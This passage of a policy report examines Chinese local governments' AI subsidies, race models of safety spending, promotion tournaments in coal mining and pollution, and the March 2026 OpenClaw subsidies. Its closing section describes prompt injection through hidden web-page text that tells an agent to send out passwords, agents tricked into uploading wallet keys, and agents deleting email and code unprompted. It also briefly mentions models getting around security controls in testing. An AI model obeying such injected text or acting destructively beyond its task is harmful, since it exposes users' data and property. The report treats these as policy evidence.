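However, growth rates from a small base can be misleading. A government-backed firm that starts with one product and grows by 500% ends with six, while a privately backed firm that starts with three and grows by a hypothetical 300% ends with 12. Privately backed firms did produce more software in total.

Government money may also have attracted private money. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both, about 71% received government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the firm directly than when the money came through another fund, which suggests that they took direct investment as a sign of official support.

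These are correlations, and the funds may have picked firms that would have grown anyway. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* says it is unclear whether the gains justify the cost. The definition of an AI firm is also very broad. It covers about 1.4 million companies whose registered business mentions terms such as "big data" or "automation", so most of them have nothing to do with frontier AI.

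### What can be inferred from Hangzhou

Hangzhou is the city that others most want to copy. Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters there, and DeepSeek is one of the "Six Little Dragons", a group of celebrated local start-ups that also includes the robot maker Unitree.

Hangzhou set up a large investment fund in June 2023, with registered capital of 10 billion yuan (TechNode, 2025), but the timing doesn't suggest that the fund created DeepSeek. *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Hangzhou's state investors bought their first stake in a developer of large models only in March 2025. By then DeepSeek was already world-famous, and the stake was in Zhipu, a Beijing company.

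Hangzhou may have helped its AI companies in ways other than investing in them. It has a strong university, many engineers who have worked at Alibaba, and a reputation for leaving companies alone. Those advantages took decades to build, so a mayor elsewhere with a five-year term can't easily reproduce them.

A single success is also weak evidence that the policy behind it worked. If 50 cities set up similar funds and one of them happens to be home to DeepSeek, people will study that city and forget the other 49. A fair test would compare cities that started with similar universities and companies but spent different amounts.

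### Whether subsidies speed up adoption

China's daily consumption of AI tokens in March 2026 was more than 1,000 times its level at the start of 2024, according to BOFIT. Local governments have encouraged this growth by issuing compute vouchers and using AI in public services.

But national totals don't show how much of the growth in AI use came from local subsidies, because other things changed too. Chinese developers made their models cheaper to run, and many let anyone download them for free. The central government also has a programme to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare and transport. Use would probably have risen sharply even without local vouchers.

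The number of vouchers that companies claim is a poor measure too. Suppose a company has a computing bill of 2 million yuan and a voucher covers half. If the company would have spent 1.5 million yuan without the voucher, the city has paid 1 million yuan for 500,000 yuan of extra use. Researchers could measure the extra use by comparing similar companies in cities that introduced vouchers at different times.

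### Whether earlier rivalry prepared the way

Defenders of local competition can fairly argue that its benefits take time to appear. After Beijing published a national AI plan in 2017, provinces and cities competed to become AI hubs, offering research parks and generous subsidies for companies and talented people. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk came to dominate world markets for facial recognition in the years that followed.

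On this view, cities paid to train a generation of engineers who could later switch to language models. Yan Junjie, for example, was an executive at SenseTime before founding MiniMax, which develops large models. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's work on police contracts supports the first half of the argument, because it shows that local governments helped facial-recognition firms produce more.

It is harder to establish that local competition has sped up AI development in China. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that China had fallen behind in language models despite years of heavy investment. The efforts that caught up mostly began outside local government programs. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Qwen came from Alibaba. City subsidies probably enlarged the pool of engineers they could hire from, but so did universities and large technology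 companies.

### Tighter local budgets since 2021

If local money had been essential to frontier models, progress should have suffered when it ran short. RAND found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing peaked around 2022 and have since levelled off or fallen. Local governments set up an average of 238 venture funds a year from 2013 to 2018, partly because officials were competing with one another. Since 2019, governments at all levels have together set up an average of 115 a year.

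Chinese models nevertheless moved closer to the frontier in these years. Private investors, large technology companies and the central government provided the money instead, and DeepSeek's shareholders are an example. This is further evidence that cities' spending did not determine how fast Chinese AI developed. Cities' tight budgets could still slow it later, if fewer small firms survive long enough to match DeepSeek's success. RAND warns of a similar risk from Beijing's growing control, which could suppress the local experimentation that contributed to China's earlier technological gains.

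## How subsidies and extra competitors change developers' spending on safety

Even if local subsidies have done little to speed up frontier AI, they could change how a developer divides its resources between making its AI more capable and making it safer. Economists and AI researchers have studied that choice mainly with mathematical models of races. None of the models described here includes a local government, but several include things a local government can do, such as cutting the price of computing power, funding a new competitor or paying for safety testing.

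### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the basic model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's safety level determines the risk for everyone. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

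A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, a team can seldom make up for weak capability by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se, where s is the safety level that all the teams share. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of x. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

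se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When e and µ both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. A team with four rivals expects to win only one time in five, so it seldom faces the extra risk created by its own lower safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 1:

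| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases risk in every row, except when teams know only their own capability, µ is high and enmity is low. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

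The race is more dangerous when the leader can see how close its nearest rival is. Suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with probability at most s − D, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The second team won't try to overtake as long as s is no more than D/e, so the leader chooses D/e.

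From this we can calculate how a subsidy would change the risk of disaster. Let e be 1, and let three teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so the risk is 70%. If a city's subsidy raises the second team's capability to 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the subsidy goes to the leader and raises its capability to 1, the risk falls to 50%. If it raises the third team's capability from 0.1 to 0.4, the risk stays at 70%.

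In this model, a team that is too far behind lets the leader win, but people may behave differently. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous actions. A subsidy that helps a struggling developer catch up might therefore make that developer more careful and the leader less careful.

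### Whether rivals can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, but real developers watch each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether watching each other lets two profit-seeking firms limit their speed without any government telling them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time. A safety benchmark, such as the state of safety research, advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms could go. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more capable firm is above the benchmark.

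Whether the firms race depends on how large the risk of racing is. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to the safe pace, because either would gain by breaking away. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. Between the two values, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. Both usually prefer pacing in this range, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.

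Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. If firms can hide new models for a while, one that breaks away builds a longer lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the danger rises when teams know more about where they stand in the race. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once. They can't punish a rival for racing, so they use what they know only to judge how little care they can get away with.

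Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the racing comes from the contest itself. In the model, three labs take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, it would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

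Labs in Gan's model hurry because they want profits sooner, because each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and because arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total fall under the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, the probability would already be down to 33%, and the change to the prize would account for only 39% of the total fall. Averaged over the two orders, the change to the prize accounts for 65%.

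These figures illustrate a scenario rather than forecast one. The 75% starting probability of catastrophe comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. Some of the contest's importance therefore comes from these assumptions. When Gan started from 25% instead, the contest's average share fell to 44%.

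The size of the prize strongly affects both spending on capability research and the risk of catastrophe. In the main case, the prize is half of what the labs stand to gain. When it is a quarter, the labs put 8% of their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. When it is three-quarters, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81%. A city that reserves its money for the leading developer adds to the prize, so it could encourage racing even if the developer spends none of the money on research. Support that doesn't depend on rank would avoid this.

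### Cutting the price of computing power

Cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on how much harder it becomes to make AI systems safe as they grow more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The paper relates its model to the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an AI system that follows human values instead of an equally capable one that doesn't.

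A developer that puts computing power Xₚ into performance and Xₛ into safety gets

performance p = B·Xₚ^β

safety s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means a four in five chance of avoiding one. B and A measure how productive the developer is at each task, and β and α measure how quickly results grow with more computing power. The safety tax depends on θ. A stronger model takes more work to make equally safe if θ is positive, and less if θ is negative. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance.

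Jensen and colleagues found that when the developers are identical, a lower price reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller. This is because doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of avoiding a disaster starts at 80%, doubling the spending raises that chance to about 83% when θ is 0.5. When θ is 2, the chance falls to about 74%, because the stronger model needs more than twice as much safety spending and gets only twice as much.

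Nobody has a good measure of θ for the most dangerous abilities. Jensen and colleagues point to research finding that as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. This might suggest a low safety tax, but making a chatbot polite is much easier than keeping a highly capable system under control.

A government can also give a discount to only one developer. Jensen and colleagues found that a small discount often lowers safety, while a very large one makes it almost certain. A large enough discount leaves the other developers unable to compete, so the favoured developer can spend on safety instead of on staying ahead. This result assumes that developers want to win but gain nothing from a stronger model once they have won.

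For discounts in between, the best recipient varies. If one developer is better at turning computing power into performance and the safety tax is fairly high, helping that developer is safer than narrowing the gap by helping the weaker one. If the tax is very high, subsidising neither is safest. Helping a developer that takes safety more seriously doesn't reliably improve safety, because its less careful rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values, so the patterns are not mathematically proven.

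Compute vouchers would often have no effect in Jensen and colleagues' model. Developers' decisions there depend on the price of the next hour of computing, and vouchers usually have a yearly limit. A developer whose bill already exceeds what the voucher covers pays the full price for any extra hour, so the voucher is equivalent to a gift of cash. Developers in the model can already buy as much computing power as they find worthwhile, so extra cash gives them no reason to change their plans.

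Extra money does matter to a developer with limited resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each expects to gain from reaching AGI, and more resources can make the outcome safer (UChicago Harris, 2026). Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because they would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, and extra resources then increase the risk.

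### Funding another developer

In most of these models, an extra competitor near the frontier makes the others less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the same resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed rather than safety. In Gan's main case, two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. With a third lab, these figures rise to 50% and 75%, and with a fourth, to 95% and 81%.

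Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total fixed. The fixed total may better describe a Chinese city that pays for an entrant's chips. The city adds money, but advanced chips are so scarce in China that the entrant would probably take them from other developers. Safety gets worse in both models, although a developer that loses chips to the entrant would also advance more slowly.

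*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached a different result, using a model in which players compete through a dangerous activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last, so a city might do more harm by funding one careless developer than several cautious ones. On this view, a fourth or fifth frontier developer is less worrying than Gan's figures suggest.

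A cautious entrant can also lower the risk in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. UChicago Harris describes a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed, which could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private rivals to behave more carefully, but only if they believe the commitment. Gan found a weaker response when only one of three labs slows to the pace set by a common rule. The other two slow only partly, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three follow the rule.

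Local governments are not well placed to fund a project of this kind. The project would have to be strong enough for frontier developers to notice, and its team would have to wait while those developers went first. A mayor who needs visible results within a few years has little reason to fund such a project.

### Paying for safety testing

Paying for tests is the most direct way for a city to raise safety spending, but it works only if the money funds tests the developer would not have run anyway. Suppose a developer plans to spend 20 million yuan on testing and the city gives it 5 million toward that. The developer can run the same tests and spend the 5 million it saves on a larger model. If the city instead pays half the cost of every test, each additional test costs the developer less, so it has a reason to run more.

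*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes the effect of such a subsidy in ordinary business. In its setting, one company provides a language model to several competing firms. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, for example, the agency loses money and reputation. Firms therefore pay for extra safety training themselves and will pay the provider more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for accidents.

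However, the provider receives only part of the benefit, because the firms bargain over the price. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Competition between the firms increases their own spending on safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals.

In Tsoy's model, whether a subsidy improves safety depends on which company receives it. While the firms do some safety training of their own, they reduce it by exactly as much as the provider's improvements are worth to them. A small subsidy to the provider therefore shifts work from the firms to the provider without making the chatbots safer. Subsidizing the firms does increase total safety training. If accidents are inversely proportional to that total, halving the firms' training costs raises it by about 41% and reduces accidents by about 29%. When the provider already does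 so much that the firms do none, the subsidy should go to the provider.

A local government might prefer to set a minimum standard for local firms, since that costs it less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that a weak standard can make products less safe if it applies only to the firms that adapt a model, because the model's creator can then do less safety work and leave those firms to make up the difference. Setting standards for both the creator and the firms avoids this problem. Tsoy's model doesn't produce the backfiring effect, which Tsoy attributes partly to Laufer and colleagues representing costs and competition more simply.

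Tsoy covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be the provider's customers, so complaints and lost sales would give the provider far less reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent everyday errors.

Frontier developers may race faster when they do more safety work, which would cancel part of the benefit. In Gan's model, labs normally devote 5% of their computing power to safety. If a rule makes them all devote 25%, they also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%. If safety research becomes more productive instead, the labs' extra speed cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain.

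In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of public money depends on what it achieves. When α is 2, β is 1 and the risk of racing is a constant 0.45, firms can't sustain a safe pace if the safety benchmark advances at half their top speed, because the risk is below the lower limit of 0.5. If public research raises the benchmark's speed to 0.8 of the firms' top speed, the upper limit falls to 0.4, which is below the risk, so racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. But if the money only makes it less dangerous to be ahead of the benchmark, the risk falls and racing becomes more attractive. Research that every developer can use is therefore a better investment than measures that only reduce the danger of being ahead.

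### Firms outside the frontier race

Most of these models describe a few rivals near the frontier, but many of the firms that local governments subsidise are far behind it. A developer of hospital software is like the team with a capability of 0.1 in the earlier example, and can grow a lot without making the leader any less careful. Gan's fourth lab raises the risk because it competes fully for the same prize, whereas small AI firms do not, even if there are a thousand of them. Tsoy's model fits these firms much better, so paying for safety tests could improve their products, though it would do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

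The models also leave out competition between governments. The closest thing to a local government is the authority that sets the price of computing power in Jensen and colleagues' model, but it acts alone and cares about safety. It could give one developer an overwhelming advantage or help no one. Rival cities that each want a successful AI company are more likely to give moderate help to several developers, which in that model is often worse for safety than no help.

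## What promotion tournaments did to mine safety and pollution control

Chinese local officials now compete for AI companies under a promotion system that earlier shaped how local governments treated coal mines and polluting factories. Researchers can count deaths and measure emissions, so mining and pollution provide some of the best evidence on how a promotion tournament affects safety. Coal-mine deaths and some kinds of pollution fell after Beijing held officials responsible for them. But officials appear to have manipulated some figures, and they neglected harms that their superiors didn't measure.

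### Why officials neglect what superiors don't measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained what economists call the multitask problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When a job has several parts and the employer rewards only the ones it can measure, workers take time away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

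Suppose a mayor's staff have 100 days to divide between courting investors and inspecting mines (the figures are invented). They spend g days on investors and s days on inspections, and each extra day on either task achieves less than the one before. The mayor wants to make this sum as large as possible:

a√g + b√s, where g + s = 100

Here a is how much growth matters to the mayor and b is how much safety matters. The sum is largest when s/g = (b/a)².

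If superiors reward only growth, a might be 1, and b might be 0.25 because the mayor may still care a little about miners. The staff then spend about six days on inspections. If superiors double the reward for growth, inspections fall to a day and a half, although the mayor cares as much about miners as before. If superiors instead reward safety enough to raise b to 1, the staff spend 50 days on each task.

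Superiors who can't measure safety can instead reward growth less. If they halve the original reward, inspections rise from six days to 20. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives can be better than strong ones when an important part of the job is hard to measure.

The example assumes a fixed amount of time, so more safety always means less growth. In Zhang's model of county assessments, officials can work harder overall when they have a second way to win, so more safety doesn't have to mean less growth.

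### Coal mines under provincial control

In 1998 Beijing handed its large state coal mines to provincial governments, which then received the mines' taxes and supervised their safety. In February 2001 it set up a national agency and took supervision back. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) uses these two changes to study what happens when a government both profits from an industry and supervises its safety.

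Jia and Nie compared coal mine death rates in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. The average was about 2.5 deaths per million tons of coal, and provincial control, from 1998 to 2000, raised the rate by about half that amount. Something else might have changed nationally in those three years, so they also compared provinces with each other. During provincial control, death rates were about twice as high where the vice governor responsible for industrial safety was a native of the province. In the years before and after, whether the vice governor was a native made no significant difference.

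Jia and Nie explain this by collusion. A mine can produce coal more cheaply with dangerous methods, and an official can take a bribe to allow them. Both sides are breaking the law, so they need to trust each other, which is easier when the official has local ties. After 81 miners died in a flood in Nandan county, Guangxi, in 2001, local officials helped the mine's owner hide the disaster. The county's head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

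Death rates were also lower where newspaper circulation was higher, as one would expect if publicity makes collusion riskier, though Jia and Nie call this result very preliminary. The later journal version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), describes the link between provincial control and deaths only as a correlation.

A similar conflict of interest could arise in AI. Several cities have invested in Zhipu, for example, and would have a financial reason to oppose a safety rule that delayed its next model.

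### Death ceilings and suspicious counts

Beijing also gave provinces "death ceilings", limits on accidental deaths that could harm officials' chances of promotion if exceeded. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found a sudden break in the distribution of reported deaths at the ceiling.

Safer workplaces alone would not normally produce such a break at the ceiling. A province limited to 500 deaths can't control accidents precisely enough to often end the year at 498 but hardly ever at 502. The break depended on fourth-quarter figures, when officials knew how close they were to the limit. Some officials may have closed mines for the last few weeks of the year, which would have saved lives, but others probably left deaths out of the reports.

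Fisman told the American Economic Association that people who set incentives for safety inspectors should consider the inspectors' point of view. Inspectors may respond by making workplaces safer, manipulating the measure, or both. Deaths are harder to hide at a large state mine than at a small private one, so the same death ceiling could produce accurate figures in one place and false ones in another.

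### Whether rivalry between cities reduced deaths

A death ceiling requires officials to keep deaths below a set number, whereas a tournament compares officials with each other. In *Race to Safety*, Shi and Xi tested whether such comparisons affected coal-mine deaths, using quarterly figures for 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011. If city leaders compete on safety, a fall in deaths in one city should push leaders of rival cities to reduce deaths in their own mines.

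When coal mine deaths in a province's other coal cities were 10% higher, a city's own deaths tended to be about 4% higher in the same quarter. The link almost disappeared between nearby cities in different provinces, whose leaders answer to different superiors. Within a province, it was stronger between cities with similar incomes, whose leaders are more likely to compete for the same posts.

The link also became stronger when superiors took safety more seriously. In 2005 Beijing raised the safety regulator to ministry rank and toughened penalties for officials. After that, a city's response to its rivals' deaths in the previous quarter more than doubled. The response was about half as strong where the city's party secretary was a native of the province, which fits Jia and Nie's account of collusion.

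False reporting doesn't seem to explain these results. They held when Shi and Xi left out the fourth quarter, and the link was no stronger in cities far from the provincial capital, where superiors find reports harder to check. Orders from the province are harder to rule out, because they could have made all its cities improve at once. Shi and Xi controlled for provincial trends and the number of new safety decrees, but accept that some shared influence may remain.

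Competition can also make safety worse, because a mayor whose rivals neglect it can neglect it too without falling behind. So the fact that deaths in rival cities rose and fell together doesn't show how many lives competition saved. China's coal-mine deaths did fall steadily from 2003. Deaths per ton fell too, so the improvement didn't come simply from mining less coal. But Beijing was reorganising the regulator and punishing officials more severely in the same years, so how much competition contributed is unknown.

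Punishment may have mattered more to local leaders than their assessment scores. In one Guangdong city, social order and workplace safety together made up 10% of these assessments in 2009. In the example of the mayor, a weight of 10% on safety and 90% on growth would lead to inspections on only about one day in 100. But officials could also lose their jobs, as the governor of Shanxi did after a disaster killed 277 people in 2008.

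Shi and Xi found no similar link for deaths in construction, manufacturing and other kinds of mining, and those deaths did not fall nearly as much. Coal mining was a national embarrassment because it employed less than 4% of industrial workers but accounted for over 45% of industrial deaths. It also had its own safety agency. Local governments therefore seem to have competed to reduce only the accidents that their superiors watched most closely.

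### What officials did about pollution

In late 2005 Beijing began using cuts in sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes acid rain, as a main criterion for judging city leaders. *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) found that the change significantly reduced emissions but also slowed economic growth.

The sacrifice may not always be necessary. *Target-setting, political incentives, and the tricky trade-off* examined growth targets and fine-particle pollution in Chinese cities from 2001 to 2010. It found a trade-off between growth and clean air, but the two tended to become compatible once officials' assessments included the environment. This finding is closer to Zhang's model than to the example of the mayor with a fixed 100 days.

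Officials did much less about pollution that their superiors couldn't see. From 2003, Beijing used readings from several hundred monitoring stations on major rivers to help decide promotions. A station can detect only pollution that enters the river upstream of it, so an official could improve the readings by controlling factories just upstream while ignoring those just downstream.

He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared the two groups of factories, which were probably similar in other ways because they were so close together. *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a summary from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that factories just upstream emitted 57% less pollution than those just downstream and were 24% less productive, mainly because they had spent more on equipment to reduce pollution. The gap appeared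 only after the new targets in 2003, and the stricter enforcement reached only a few kilometres upstream.

The cost was large for such a limited improvement. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018), an earlier presentation of the research, roughly estimated that the programme reduced national output by more than 200 billion yuan a year. It also found no gap in industries that don't pollute.

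Officials can also satisfy a target by reducing the wrong pollutant. Along the Yangtze, regulators focused on chemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen is needed to break down the pollution in water. Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016), in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, found that officials had little reason to control other pollutants that did more harm. Because the rules were stricter in some places, polluting businesses moved upstream, where their waste affected more of the river.

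In *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, Cao, Weng and colleagues used daily data to show that air quality became significantly worse once a city was certain to meet its target while there was still time left in the period. Air quality tended to improve in cities that were certain to miss their targets, perhaps because officials wanted to limit the embarrassment. A ranking has an advantage over a pass mark in this respect, since an official who has already done well can still lose to a rival who does better.

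### When a tournament can improve safety

A promotion tournament can reduce a harm only if superiors care enough about it to judge officials by it. If they do, the evidence from mines and rivers suggests that the tournament works best when people can count the harm, it appears during an official's term, superiors can trace it to a place, and someone else checks the official's figures. Coal-mine deaths came close to meeting all four conditions after 2001, but AI harms vary much more in how well they meet them.

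| Condition | Coal-mine deaths | Everyday AI security failures | Catastrophic AI accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can count the harm | Yes, though some mines hide deaths | Partly, since many victims never notice | No, too rare to compare cities |
| It appears during an official's term | Yes | Usually | Probably not |
| Superiors can trace it to a place | Yes, to the mine | Sometimes, to the developer or user | Perhaps to a developer, but the victims could be anywhere |
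| Someone else checks | National safety agency, newspapers | Customers and security researchers | Outside testers can check for warning signs |

### Everyday security failures

Everyday security failures might include a hospital chatbot leaking patients' records, or an attacker tricking an AI assistant into sending a company's money to the wrong account. Such failures are common enough for superiors to compare cities by their number, and many become known within months. A tournament could therefore give a mayor a reason to help local companies fix their software.

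The counts would be easy to distort. Companies often prefer to hide a leak, and a city that encouraged them to report honestly would look worse than one that didn't. Some officials would probably misreport the counts, as some did under death ceilings and, according to *The Limits of Meritocracy*, under the One Child Policy.

A national agency could reduce this problem by trying to break into a sample of AI systems in each city and ranking the cities by how many attacks succeeded. The agency would need to choose the systems at random and test them without notice. If mayors knew the sample in advance, they could secure those systems and neglect the rest, as officials did with factories on either side of a monitoring station.

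Superiors would also have to decide which city is responsible for a failure. A developer in Hangzhou might run its model in a computing centre in Inner Mongolia for a hospital in Sichuan. The mayor of Hangzhou has the most influence over the developer, but the patients live elsewhere. If superiors counted only failures that hurt a city's own residents, the mayor would have little reason to act.

### Rare catastrophes

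Rankings are much less useful for an accident that may never happen. Suppose lax supervision raises the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe in a city from 0.1% to 0.5%. Over a four-year term, a careful city would have a 99.6% chance of avoiding one, and a careless city would have a 98% chance. In almost 98% of cases, superiors would see two equally clean records. They would then probably promote the careless mayor, who had more time to attract investment.

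When accidents are frequent, a city's safety record is a good guide to how careful it is. If a careful city can expect four fatal mine accidents a year and a careless one eight, and the accidents are independent, the careful city will have the better record over four years about 99% of the time.

A city's leaders would also suffer only a small part of the damage from a nationwide catastrophe, while their city would get much of the tax revenue and growth from the developer. Even perfect information about the risk wouldn't change that.

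Superiors could judge officials by warning signs instead. Jia and Nie describe a 2010 gas explosion in Henan that killed 32 miners. Gas levels had passed the safety limit 22 hours earlier, but managers ignored the warning. An inspector who counted such readings could have identified a dangerous mine before anyone died. For AI, the equivalents might be failed tests for dangerous abilities, or cases where a model got around its security controls during testing.

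These measures would be available within an official's term, and outside testers could check them. But a developer can train a model to pass a known test without making it safer in other ways, much as officials along the Yangtze reduced the pollutant they were judged on and paid less attention to worse ones. Developers that had to report their own near misses would also have a reason not to look hard for them.

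Holmström and Milgrom's work suggests two other remedies. Superiors could give local officials less credit for attracting AI developers, so that officials would gain less by neglecting safety. Superiors could also assign safety supervision to people who gain nothing from a developer's growth, as Beijing tried to do for coal mines in 2001.

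## How Chinese local governments treat AI safety

In March 2026, several Chinese districts competing for AI business offered companies money to use OpenClaw, a popular AI program. Within days, two national agencies warned that the program posed serious security risks.

### What OpenClaw does and why it is risky

In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. OpenClaw has no AI model of its own (Gordon 2026, *‘Raise a lobster’*), so the user connects it to one from an AI company. OpenClaw gives the model instructions for dividing a goal into smaller tasks, connections to tools such as email and calendars, and a memory of what the agent has done so far. Chinese users call it the "lobster" after its logo. One Friday, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's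 headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing it.

An agent needs wide permissions to work unattended. According to a security notice from Shanghai Jianqiao University, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, OpenClaw can run system commands, open local files, call outside services and install extensions. Attackers can exploit this access through prompt injection, for example by hiding text on a web page that tells any AI reading it to send out the user's passwords. A chatbot with no access to the computer can't obey, but OpenClaw might. Gordon reports that attackers have tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Other agents have deleted emails and code with no attacker involved.

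The university also warned about malicious plugins and said that strangers who charge to install the software could add spyware. Older versions accepted connections from other computers by default, and more than 340,000 installations worldwide were open to the internet.

### The subsidies and the warnings

On Saturday 7 March 2026, Longgang, a manufacturing district of Shenzhen, published draft subsidies for OpenClaw and for "one-person companies", in which a founder uses AI to do the work of a team. Wuxi's high-tech zone published its own draft on Monday. That day, Baptista reported similar drafts from Hefei's high-tech zone and a city in Suzhou in *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*. The report noted that regulators had already raised concerns about OpenClaw. On Tuesday Longhua, another Shenzhen district, offered up to 20 million yuan for key projects,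 according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).

That evening, the national cyber emergency centre issued an alert that called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", China Daily (2026) reported. On Wednesday the industry ministry's vulnerability database published advice to install official updates, limit the software's exposure to the internet and give it only the permissions it needs, according to Caixin's *MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that government agencies and state-owned companies were also warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices.

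Longgang carried on and held an OpenClaw conference on 14 March, where engineers from the AI developer Moonshot installed the software for free, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that her city would soon have OpenClaw policies too, although the province had little AI industry. She explained that a government that doesn't keep talking about AI "may appear to lag behind". Officials gave Outlook magazine much the same reason for building computing centres they didn't need.

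Central bodies issued most of the warnings, but they also promoted OpenClaw. On the day the industry ministry gave its advice, the National Supercomputing Internet, a national computing platform, offered each user 10 million free tokens to run it. In May, three central agencies released the first national policy on AI agents, which encourages their development while calling for them to be safe and controllable, according to *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026).

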